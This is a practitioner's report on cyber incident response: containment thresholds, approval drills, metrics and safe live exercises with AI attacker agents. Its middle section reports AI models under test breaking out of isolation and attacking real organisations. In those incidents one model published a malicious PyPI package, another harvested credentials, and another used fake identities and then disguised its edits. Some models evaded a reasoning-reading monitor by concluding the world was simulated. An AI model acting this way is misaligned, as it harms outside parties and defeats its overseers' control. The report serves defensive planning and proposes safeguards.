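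Planners can't rely on Cyber Shield this winter. But if it succeeds, owners will have to tell the agents what they may do, and a firm that has already decided this for its staff and software will have less to work out.

### When software should act before a review

Whether a person or system should contain an attack without asking depends on which mistake would cost more. Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, *C* the cost of containing a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss if a real attack continues while staff review the alert.

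If the software acts immediately, it causes an unnecessary cost only when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Containing a real attack also disrupts work, but staff would contain it after the review anyway, so that disruption counts equally on both sides. Acting immediately is cheaper when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*. The software should therefore act when:

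*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly isolating the sales server costs the pump manufacturer £20,000 in late orders, and that waiting for a review during a real attack costs an extra £2 million. Software should then isolate the server without asking if the probability of a real attack is above a threshold of 20,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 1 percent. It should do so even if 98 of every 100 such alerts are false. Suddenly stopping the computer that controls the furnaces might cost £1.5 million in damage and lost production. If waiting during a real attack still costs an extra £2 million, the threshold rises to about 43 percent.

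*L* is the cost of the delay, not of the whole attack, so it depends on how quickly people can act. The £2 million estimate is based on the firm waiting for an executive until minute 225, by which time the attacker has had privileged access for 45 minutes. An analyst with standing permission would finish at minute 75. If there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker does the same damage by then, *L* falls to £100,000 and the threshold for the sales server rises to about 17 percent. A firm that shortens its approval process therefore has less need for automatic containment.

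### Why the probability is hard to know

A supplier's accuracy figure doesn't give *p*, the probability that an alert is real. Suppose the sales server has 2,000 unusual but harmless logins a year and one malicious one. A rule that always catches the attack and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless logins raises 21 alerts, only one of them real. The supplier could fairly call the rule 99 percent accurate, but *p* is about 5 percent. That is above the 1 percent threshold that applies when the alternative is waking an executive, so in that case the firm should let the software act at night. It is below the 17 percent threshold that applies when an analyst with standing permission is on duty, so the firm should then leave the decision to the analyst.

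If the malicious login comes only once in ten years, *p* drops to about 0.5 percent and even the first case no longer justifies automatic action. Few firms could tell from their own records which of these situations they are in. To show at the usual 95 percent confidence level that *p* is below 1 percent, the firm would need about 300 reviewed alerts with no real attack among them. At 20 alerts a year, that would take 15 years. Attackers' habits would change long before then, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

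The evidence behind an alert can also become outdated. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI's December notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to attacks. The FBI recommends vetting the addresses before blocking any, because cloud providers reassign them and one that an attacker used in October may belong to a legitimate service in December. A rule that isolates any machine contacting a listed address would therefore become less reliable every month, even if nobody changed it.

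Automatic containment may make *p* harder to estimate, because isolating a machine stops the activity that would have shown whether the attack was real. Before turning on automatic containment, the firm can run the rule for a month in a mode that only records what it would have done. Staff can then investigate each recorded case and count the false alarms without wrongly isolating any machines.

### False alarms that come together

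The formula applies to one alert at a time, which works only if false alarms are more or less independent. If each of the firm's 400 computers has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly isolated on any day, and the errors are independent, the software wrongly isolates about two machines every five days, and a technician can easily release them. But the software could instead make no errors for 999 days and then, after a faulty update, isolate all 400 machines on the thousandth. Both patterns have the same average number of errors, so the formula gives the same threshold, although the second stops the whole company.

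It can help to limit how many machines the software may isolate without asking. For example, it might isolate up to five machines an hour, then have to ask the on-call analyst before isolating more. In a fast attack, that limit could let an intruder reach a sixth machine, so the analyst needs standing permission to raise it. An exercise can test this by having the software report that it has reached its limit while more alerts are arriving. The analyst then has to check whether the isolated machines share a recent update or show separate signs of an intruder.

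Attackers can also trigger containment on purpose. If a firm's software isolates any server that receives a burst of suspicious requests, an extortionist who can't break into the server could still take it offline by sending them. The formula fails here even if *p* is high, because the attack is real but isolating the server causes the outage the attacker wants. This example is inferred from how such rules work, not drawn from an observed attack.

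Software should therefore not take an important system offline in response to signs that any outsider can produce, such as failed requests. A successful login from a new address followed by a new administrator account is better evidence, because the attacker has to get in first. The software can also take a smaller step, such as blocking the source of the requests and leaving the server running. Before an exercise, the planner can check whether a stranger on the internet could trigger each automatic rule.

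### Four drills for approval and reversal

The drills below use a copy of the alert queue and a spare server, and a controller stops any order that would reach a production system. One or two managers know the dates.

| Drill | What the organiser arranges | What to time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine attack at 3 a.m. | The queue shows "dealer-sync" logging in to the sales server from a new address. A new administrator account appears soon afterwards. | From the alert to the order, and from the order to the isolation of the spare server | The analyst rings an executive first, although standing permission covers the case |
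| A false alarm on a critical system | An unknown laptop sends commands to the furnace controller. It belongs to a maintenance contractor. | From the alert to a conversation with the duty engineer | Someone orders the furnaces to stop, or closes the alert, without ringing the engineer |
| An unreachable executive | An action requires the duty executive's approval, but the executive has agreed not to answer. | From the first call to a decision by someone entitled to make it | The caller keeps trying the same number, or nobody knows who decides next |
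| Reversal of a wrong isolation | A controller isolates a spare server running a copy of the order system. The evidence shows a false alarm. | From the isolation to the first order that goes through | Staff reconnect the server but never check that orders work |

The first two drills belong together, because if every alarm at three in the morning is an attack, an analyst who always isolates the machine gets a perfect score. Mixing attacks and false alarms in a random order prevents this, as long as the alerts look equally urgent. In the furnace drill, a good analyst might cut the controller's connection to the office network, leave the furnaces running, and then ring the engineer. The planner should find out beforehand whether the furnaces can run without that connection.

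Making the executive unreachable tests what happens if nobody answers, which people often leave out of the plan. A workable rule might give the executive ten minutes to answer and the deputy another ten, after which the incident lead decides. In the night-time example, the calls would begin at minute 85 and the technician would finish at minute 125, well before the attacker at minute 180. The deputy is a poor backup if both are on the same flight, so the drill is worth running in a week when they are travelling together.

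In the reversal drill, the data collector notes when the isolation began, when someone recognised the mistake, when an authorised person approved the release, and when the first order went through. The longest gap between these times shows which step to fix. In case the alarm was not entirely false, staff should save evidence such as disk images and copies of memory before reconnecting the server. CISA wants teams to be able to preserve such evidence quickly. A simulator can also ring as an angry warehouse manager and demand the server back. An intruder could make the same call, so whoever takes it should ring back on a known number before releasing anything.

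The result gives a better estimate of *C*. If isolating a sales server costs £5,000 an hour and reversing the isolation takes four hours, a false alarm costs the £20,000 in the example. With 20 false alarms for every real attack and an *L* of £2 million, automatic isolation stops being worthwhile when a false alarm costs more than £100,000, which means it takes more than 20 hours to reverse. A firm that can reverse a mistake in half an hour can reasonably let software act on much weaker evidence.

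### Checking that the permission exists

Signed permission is weak evidence that an analyst can isolate the sales server at night. The analyst's account may lack the necessary rights, or the SOC contractor may forbid its staff to touch a customer's servers without calling first. The organiser can ask the analyst to isolate a spare server with the same access settings as the real one, using only the account and equipment available on a normal night shift. If the console rejects the command, the analyst does not have the permission in practice. The organiser can also question analysts from different shifts separately about what they may do without asking. If their answers differ, some of them will hesitate during an attack.

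Automatic actions need a similar check. The organiser runs a harmless program that triggers the rule on a spare laptop, then times the isolation and the review. Checking the log of earlier actions is just as useful. If the software isolated 20 machines last quarter and only three cases have a reviewer's note, the firm is letting software act alone, even if its policy requires review.

Staff also need to believe that managers will support them after a mistake. In the sales server example, 20 of every 21 justified isolations will be false alarms, so managers who judge the analyst by the outcome would criticise a correct decision nearly every time. They should instead ask whether the evidence at the time met the agreed conditions. The organiser should sit in on the conversation the morning after a false-alarm drill, because if the sales director asks why nobody rang first, the analyst will probably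 ring first next time.

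## Running a live exercise with an AI attacker safely

In the approval drills, a controller decides when "dealer-sync" logs in and when a new administrator account appears. An AI agent would make those choices itself, which can make an exercise more demanding. But in 2026, several AI agents under test attacked real organisations that had no part in the test.

### When an AI attacker is worth the risk

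An AI attacker is more useful than a script when the defenders' actions change what happens next. If they disable an account, for example, the agent looks for another way through the network. Speed alone is a weak reason to use an agent, because a script can follow a route the planner already knows just as fast.

An agent can also attack the same network many times. Suppose a firm hopes that a new containment rule will raise the share of attacks its software stops from 50 to 80 percent. With the same error limits as in the trials discussed earlier, it would need 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.3², or about 36 runs with the rule and 36 without it. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range, the model would cost about $12,000 in total. Repeated runs are suitable only for testing automatic defences, because staff would soon recognise the attack and few firms could spare their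 analysts for 72 afternoons.

Finally, an agent may find a route the planner did not think of. For example, the planner may build the exercise around the dealer portal without knowing that an old backup account also opens the sales server. On a range, the agent can find this route only if somebody copied that account along with the server.

Human testers also find unexpected routes. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, made nine valid findings and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that excludes the cost of people to prepare the network and watch the agent. The agents also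 reported more false findings than the professionals did. Models have improved since, so the comparison would probably favour agents more now.

| | AI agent | Human red team | Scripted replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Reacts to each block at machine speed | Reacts with judgement, but at human pace | Follows a known route at any speed, with a few prepared branches |
| Repeatability | Easy to run again, but may take a different route each time | Poor, because the testers learn and tire | Identical every time |
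| Cost | Low for each run, plus the range and supervision | High, up to hundreds of thousands of euros for a threat-led test | Planning time, then almost nothing |
| Control | Weakest, because the agent may misread or ignore a limit | Good, because the controller can phone the testers | Strongest, because the script contains every step |

Most organisations should start with a scripted attack. If an analyst misses a login alert during the script, an AI agent would only reveal the same fault at greater risk. An agent becomes worthwhile once the team regularly defeats the scripted attack, or when the organisation wants to compare automated defences.

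### Crossed Swords and research with defenders

The most prominent exercise with AI agents so far is Crossed Swords, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn held from 2 to 6 November 2026. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part. They built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations with the help of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that the exercise emphasised human oversight.

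*Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky) describes AI integration and experimentation as already part of the 2025 edition, which had about 240 participants. The exercise trains military commanders and technical specialists in both attack and defence. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the agents' role as part of the training in offensive operations.

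The organisers do not appear to have published results, such as how often an agent reached its objective or a person had to stop one. A company can therefore cite Crossed Swords as a precedent for using agents under human control, but not as evidence that the agents improve defenders' response.

Researchers have published little about AI attackers facing human defenders. The CIDeX 2025 comparison of AEGIS with handmade attacks used participants' ratings rather than defenders' response times.

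The evidence on automated defenders is somewhat stronger. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone and colleagues ran AI agents in 23 contests where each side attacked the other's machine and repaired its own. The defending agents fixed weaknesses in 54.3 percent of cases, while the attacking agents got in 28.3 percent of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when their services also had to keep working, and to 15.2 percent when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Under those stricter rules, the study found no significant difference between attack and defence.

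These were contests between older models on small targets, so the percentages are weak evidence about a company's network. The scoring is still worth copying, because an exercise that counts only blocked attacks would reward a defender, human or software, for switching off the sales server at the first alert. Tests on a range without defenders, like the AI Security Institute's, provide even less evidence about the response.

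### How models under test reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face's systems that month. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

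All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the internet. The models also ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

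In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one in four runs. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The model needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to find money for a phone number before it found a free email service. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour, and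 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the intended one, then broke into a company's web application. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic later reran the model from earlier points in the record, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

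Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. An organiser therefore can't count on outsiders to report that an exercise has reached their systems.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off some safeguards. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread over 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

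In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. After someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

These actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through the anonymity network Tor. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law News reports that AISI disabled everyone's access to the tested models later that day and briefed the NCSC. AISI found no resulting harm.

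Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's.

### Why telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour because, in their reasoning, the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September and now finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and kept pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

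The evidence comes partly from reruns in which Anthropic changed what the model saw. When Anthropic made the outside world look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence that the outside world was real. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

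Telling a model that everything is simulated may make matters worse. A good range looks real, so a model that accepts this claim can treat any real company it encounters as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. It also asks that every prompt state which targets and actions are allowed, which none of the prompts in its four incidents did.

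Clear instructions are worth having, but an organiser can't rely on them alone. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation. As with the call-out drills, even if all 20 rehearsals were clean, the true failure rate could still be 14 percent.

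A live exercise carries a danger that tests without defenders do not. Anthropic and AISI both found that agents may look beyond their assigned targets when a task seems impossible, and good defenders make the attacker's task impossible. When the pump manufacturer's team isolates the sales server, the agent loses its legitimate target and may start looking for another. The organiser should therefore end the run as soon as the team has contained the attack, and give the agent a permitted way to stop earlier.

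### A safety procedure for live exercises

A firm with one IT manager can hire a specialist that already runs AI attackers on a range, and use the table to question the supplier. It should not build any of this itself. Anthropic requires several of these safeguards from outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced protection. The rest are based on the incidents or on ordinary penetration testing practice.

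| Safeguard | What the organiser arranges | Check before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and scope | A signed document that lists the systems, actions and hours, and who may stop the exercise | Every system's owner has signed, including suppliers |
| Isolation | A network that blocks all outside traffic except the connection to the AI model | Someone tries to reach the internet from every machine on the range and fails |
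| Dummy data and credentials | Invented customers, and passwords that work nowhere else | Someone tries the passwords on the real systems |
| Spending and time limits | A fixed budget, and access that expires at a set time | A short trial run ends by itself at the limit |
| Supervision | A person who does nothing but watch, and software that ends the run at the first breach of scope | A harmless breach sets off the alarm |
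| Stop control | A switch outside the range that cuts the network and the agent's access to its model | The watcher stops a trial run |
| Notice | Written notice to the model provider, cloud provider, SOC contractor and affected suppliers | Each has confirmed and given a number that someone will answer |
| Logs | Records of network traffic and of the agent's actions, in a place it can't reach | Someone finds a trial run's actions in both records |
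| Clean-up | A clean copy of every machine, and a list of its accounts, programs and settings | A technician restores one machine from the copy |

Isolation matters most because it works whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings. The organiser should check it before every run, as a setting may have changed since the last one. The connection to the model remains open and sends the provider whatever the agent reads, which is another reason to use invented data. The key for that connection should stay outside the range so that the agent can't take it.

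OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment, so someone also needs to test the isolation by trying to defeat it. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. A company that buys an exercise can ask the supplier for the results of such a test, and should also ask for proof that the task has at least one intended solution.

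The watcher should pay more attention to network traffic than to the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A person alone is too slow, because an agent making three requests per second would make 60 more in the 20 seconds that a watcher might need to understand an alarm and reach the switch.

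In an exercise, the watcher should be able to end all traffic within seconds. AISI's one-hour response was quick for an unexpected incident, but the malicious PyPI package reached 15 systems in about the same time. The switch should also cut off any machine the agent has broken into, because a program it left there could keep running. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent.

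A time limit would have shortened Anthropic's incidents, in which runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The organiser of a three-hour exercise has no reason to leave an agent running overnight. The organiser could also set a spending limit, starting at two or three times the expected cost of a run, and have the provider's system enforce it.

The choice of model affects how much protection the exercise has. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents, but safeguards like these can also block much of a legitimate exercise. Vetted testers who face fewer refusals therefore need stronger isolation. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside provider would notice misuse or cut off access.

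After the exercise, technicians delete the range or restore every machine from its clean copy. This also protects the next run, since AISI's agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. On any system that stays in use, someone who did not operate the agent compares the system's accounts, programs and settings with the list made before the exercise, because the agent's report of what it changed is not proof. That person also replaces every credential the agent could have seen. If the agent reached anything outside the range, the organiser has to tell the owner and help to clean up, as AISI did with GitHub.

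The organiser should also keep a register of every run and the location of its logs. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. A company with only a small number of runs, such as ten, can read every log.

### Telling the exercise from a real attack

A real intruder may arrive during the exercise. If a firm gets one urgent, genuine alert a month on average, the chance of getting at least one in a three-hour period is about 0.4 percent. Over a 12-week covert test, the chance rises to about 94 percent.

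If the exercise runs on a cyber range, its alerts should go to a separate queue, and at least one analyst should keep watching the queue for real alerts. Analysts can still confuse the two kinds of alert, for example when a range machine has the same name as a real one. In a covert test on production systems, defenders see exercise alerts and real alerts in the same queue.

Defenders should treat every suspicious event as real until the controller confirms otherwise. A label such as "authorized-security-scan" doesn't prove that an event is part of the exercise, and neither does an internet address alone, since an intruder could take over the machine that runs the test. The analyst gives the controller the machine, account and time of the event. In a covert test, the manager who receives the escalation does this instead. The controller then looks for all three in the network log, which the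 agent can't edit.

Suppose the analyst reports that the backup account logged in to the sales server at 14:22. If the agent's log records that login, the exercise can continue. If the log has no such entry, or the controller can't find it within five minutes, the watcher stops the agent and everyone treats the login as a real intrusion. It is better to lose an afternoon to an unnecessary stop than to mistake an intruder for the agent and risk leaving them on the server overnight.

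Stopping the agent also helps to distinguish its activity from a real intruder's. Any hostile activity that continues after the agent has lost its network connection probably comes from someone else, once the technicians have ruled out programs the agent left running. If the activity stops, an intruder may still be present and waiting, so the responders should still investigate the unexplained login. The controller should give them the full list of the agent's actions so that they don't spend hours investigating those too.

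Everyone who knows about the exercise needs a phrase that means "this is real", such as "no play". The controller says it by phone and repeats it in the incident channel. The exercise should not resume that day, even if the alert that prompted the call turns out to be harmless, because staff will no longer know which alerts to treat as real.

### When production use is unjustified

Running an AI attacker on production systems instead of a range removes the best safeguard in the procedure, which is isolation from the internet. A working company needs the internet for email, orders and suppliers, and each of these connections could give the agent a way out. The owner can still block most outgoing traffic from the machines in scope. If that is impossible, or if nobody can stop the agent within seconds, the test should not go ahead.

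A live exercise is also unjustified if a mistake could injure someone or interrupt an essential service, as with the pump manufacturer's furnaces or a hospital's patient records. It is equally unjustified if a supplier or cloud provider has not agreed, if real customer data would reach the model's provider without a legal basis, or if the firm has never restored the affected systems from backup. A model without its usual safeguards does not belong on a production network at all, given what such models did in expert-designed tests.

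A firm should postpone an otherwise acceptable test if it is investigating a possible intrusion or has half its technicians on leave. It should also wait if its last penetration test found serious weaknesses that it hasn't fixed, because it already knows what an agent would probably exploit.

Even when none of these objections applies, an organisation may be able to answer its question more cheaply and safely. The pump manufacturer could let an agent attack a copy of the dealer portal on a cyber range, then ask human testers to try the agent's route on the real portal.

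## Measuring the response and fixing what the exercise found

Either a live exercise or a tabletop can show whether the team would have stopped the intrusion, as long as somebody decided beforehand which moments to time and who would write them down. This is true even though a tabletop may leave only a page of notes, while a live exercise may give the organiser a complete record of what the attacker did.

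### What to time and count

The first four measures in the table start when the attacker first touches the organisation's systems, as in the time budget. If the clock started at the alert, a team whose monitoring took two hours to detect the attack would appear faster than it was.

| Measure | What the data collector records | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | When the first alert or report about the attack reaches a person | Alert queue, call record |
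| Time to a correct judgement | When someone writes down that the attack is real and names an affected system | Ticket |
| Time to a decision | When a person entitled to do so orders containment, or an automatic rule acts | Call record, collector's notes |
| Time to completed containment | When the intruder loses the last way in | Controller's list of the intruder's access |
| Share of access removed | Accounts, machines and programs the intruder has lost, divided by all those it held | The same list |
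| Wrong isolations | Harmless machines and accounts that staff or software cut off, and for how long | Log of the isolation tool |
| Time to notice a faulty AI tool | Minutes from its first wrong output until someone reports a doubt | List of altered outputs, collector's notes |
| Time to work without the tool | Minutes from its failure until staff handle the first alert by hand, and how long a standard set of alerts then takes | Copy of the alert queue |

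The team's announcement is a poor guide to when containment was complete. Suppose the intruder at the pump manufacturer has six points of access: three accounts, the dealer portal, the sales server and a remote-access program on a warehouse computer. If the team removes everything except the remote-access program, it scores 83 percent (five out of six), yet the intruder can come back within minutes. The report should therefore give both the percentage and any access the intruder still had.

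The report should also list separately the wrong isolations that met the agreed conditions, so that nobody counts them as the analyst's mistakes.

The clocks used to time the response have to agree. An alert queue may show universal time while the phone shows local time, and a five-minute difference between the phone and the ticketing system can make an order appear to come before the judgement that led to it. The collector can prevent this by writing down the time shown on every system at the start of the exercise.

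If an expected event never happens during the exercise, the evaluators should record that instead of leaving the cell blank. For example, if the team has not contained the attack when the exercise ends after 240 minutes, the entry should read "not contained in 240 minutes" and count as a failure. Blank cells would leave the worst results out of the average.

### How a median hides the night shift

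Suppose the pump manufacturer times eleven drills in a year. The eight daytime drills end in containment after 140, 145, 150, 150, 150, 155, 160 and 165 minutes, and the three night drills after 220, 225 and 240. The median of 155 minutes and the mean of 173 are both below the 180 minutes the attacker needs, but the attacker won all three night drills.

The drills also overrepresent working hours. Eight of the eleven took place in working hours, but a 40-hour working week covers only 24 percent of the 168 hours in a week. If an intrusion is equally likely to begin at any hour, and the team always stops the attacker during working hours and never outside them, as in the drills, the firm would stop about one intrusion in four rather than eight in eleven.

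It is better to report each shift separately, with the number of drills in which the defenders beat the attacker and the slowest time. This firm would report eight out of eight by day, none out of three at night, and a slowest time of 240 minutes. An executive can understand those numbers without knowing what a median is.

### Confidence and vendors' scores

Participants' ratings shouldn't count towards these measures, because people can't rate what they failed to notice. For example, the analyst who accepted most of the false verdicts in the triage drill might well have thought it went well.

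Managers' confidence in their defences is a related problem, though the best-publicised evidence is weak. *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), from SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges, reports a survey of 93 senior security and IT leaders. Of these, 78 percent had high confidence in their defences, but about a fifth were unsure how long their teams took to detect or respond to attacks. SimSpace presents these answers alongside scores from its own platform, which measure, from 0 to 1, how much of a simulated attack a team detects, investigates and acts on correctly. New teams typically score 0.25 to 0.50, and experienced teams 0.60 to 0.80 or higher.

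The survey answers and the scores aren't matched by team, so nobody can tell whether the confident leaders had the weak teams. The press release, *Nearly 80% of Security Leaders Report High Confidence in Their AI Defenses* (2026), makes the gap look larger by contrasting the 78 percent with scores "as low as 30%", the low end of the range. The scoring method is proprietary, and the report doesn't give the number of teams.

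SimSpace also reports that teams gain 0.03 to 0.05 per exercise on average. Its fitted curve is 0.4761 + 0.1434 × ln(*x*), where *x* is the exercise number. That gives 0.48 for the first exercise, 0.73 for the sixth and 0.83 for the twelfth. The trade publication Halldale wrote in *AI Confidence Outpaces Actual Cybersecurity Readiness Scores* (2026) that frequent simulations improve scores by 20 to 50 percent "per event", but SimSpace claims that improvement for a whole series of exercises.

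Even the smaller gains may come partly from practice with the platform itself and from teams that do badly dropping out. Immersive, another seller of exercises, found that its customers' resilience scores have stayed flat or fallen by an average of 3 percent since 2023, according to SecurityInformed. An organisation will learn more about whether its team has improved from its own eleven drills than from either company's figures.

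### What predicted success in student exercises

Independent researchers have only begun to study what distinguishes successful teams. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 23 teams with 76 members, nearly all students, in the Czech Republic and Estonia. In five exercises of about 90 minutes each, the teams handled fictional incidents by email and with simulated tools. The software recorded every action and which of up to 18 tasks each team completed, such as blocking an address or advising a user.

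Three coders sorted the emails into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. The researchers then compared the level each task required with the highest level in the team's emails about it. They scored a match as 0, a neighbouring level as 1, and anything further away as 2.

Each extra point of mismatch was associated with 35 percent lower odds of completing the task (odds ratio 0.65, 95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90). For a team with a 70 percent chance of success at a perfect match, one point of mismatch would lower the chance to about 60 percent. The level of the emails alone made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the mismatch.

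The effect is real but small. Mismatch and email level together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in success. The scoring also has a weakness. The researchers gave the worst mismatch score to cases without any email, which made up a fifth of the total, and most of these were simple tasks that didn't require one.

In the second part of the study, a statistical model predicted whether a team would complete a task. The researchers measured its accuracy as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen completed task above an uncompleted one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.54 using only counts of the Bloom levels, 0.73 using either the text of the emails or the record of actions and timings, and 0.80 using both.

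The results are correlations, so they don't show that better emails would make a team succeed. A firm with one response team also couldn't train such a model. But the study is a good reason to keep the messages and timestamped actions as well as the final score, because both carried information about success. A reviewer can also look by hand for mismatches between questions and replies. If the executive asks whether to shut down the sales server and the analyst replies with a list of log entries, the executive still needs the analyst's judgement to decide.

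### How much a few drills can prove

The limits given earlier for the call-out drills come from a short formula, which also applies to rehearsals of the fallback for a failed AI tool. If the true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits the results, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

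*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten drills, *p* is 0.26, so a fallback that fails about one time in four could still pass all ten. The table gives this limit for other numbers of drills and for a series with one failure.

| Drills | Highest failure rate that fits no failures | Highest failure rate that fits one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |

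Ten drills that all test the same analyst on a Tuesday morning are weaker evidence than the table indicates, because they mostly measure how that analyst performs at that time. Spreading the drills across people and shifts makes the results more independent.

A modest improvement is also hard to detect with only a few drills. If three of ten drills failed last year and one of ten fails this year, the team may have improved. But even if it had not, four failures spread at random across the twenty drills would produce a drop at least that large 29 percent of the time.

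### Changing one condition at a time

A few drills can be enough to show a large effect if the organiser changes only one thing between them. Suppose the pump manufacturer gives its analysts standing permission to isolate the sales server, installs a new alert tool in the same month, and then sees the night-time response fall from 225 minutes to 90. It won't know which change caused the drop.

To test the permission alone, the organiser can pick eight nights and draw lots to decide which four use the new rule. On the other four, the analyst still has to ask an executive. Staffing and tools stay the same, and the alerts are equally hard but differ enough that nobody can repeat a remembered answer. There are 70 ways to choose four nights out of eight, so if the permission made no difference, the chance of the four fastest responses all falling on the permission nights would be 1 in 70. That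 result would therefore be strong evidence that the permission speeds up the response.

Some changes, such as a new contract with the SOC, can't be switched on and off at random between drills. The organiser can instead run several drills before the change and several after it, and also time a step that the change shouldn't affect, such as isolating servers. If approval takes 100 minutes less but technicians also isolate servers twice as fast, practice probably explains part of the gain.

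SimSpace reports that teams' performance initially falls by 10 to 20 percent when they adopt a new tool. This is vendor evidence, but it is plausible, and a firm that tests a tool only in its first week could reject a good product.

### Running the after-action review

The measurements show where the time went. To find out why, the organiser has to ask the people who were there, preferably on the same day. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for US child welfare agencies, describes a common order of topics, which suits a cyber exercise well with a few additions:

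1. Before the meeting, the data collector combines the attacker's log, the tickets and the calls into one timeline. The organiser appoints a note-taker and someone the team respects to lead.
2. The leader explains the purpose and the rules. The review is for learning, and nobody will use it in a performance appraisal.
3. The team describes what should have happened, with the response plan open on the table.
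4. The group goes through the timeline. At each delay, the person who was acting explains what they knew at that moment.
5. The team picks out what went well and why, so that a later change to the plan doesn't remove it by accident.
6. For each problem, the group looks for the cause and proposes a change.
7. The note-taker reads out the actions, each with a name beside it, and the people named agree to them before they leave.

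The leader's wording affects how people respond. AHRQ PSNet's *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively* summarises a study of 50 recorded debriefs, in which participants reflected more when the debriefer used "advocacy-inquiry", which means stating an observation and a concern openly, then asking for the other person's view. In the pump manufacturer's review, the leader could tell the analyst: "You rang the executive at ten past three, although the permission covers this server. I'm worried that it isn't clear. How did it look to you?" An analyst who is asked only "Why did you ring?" is likely to become defensive.

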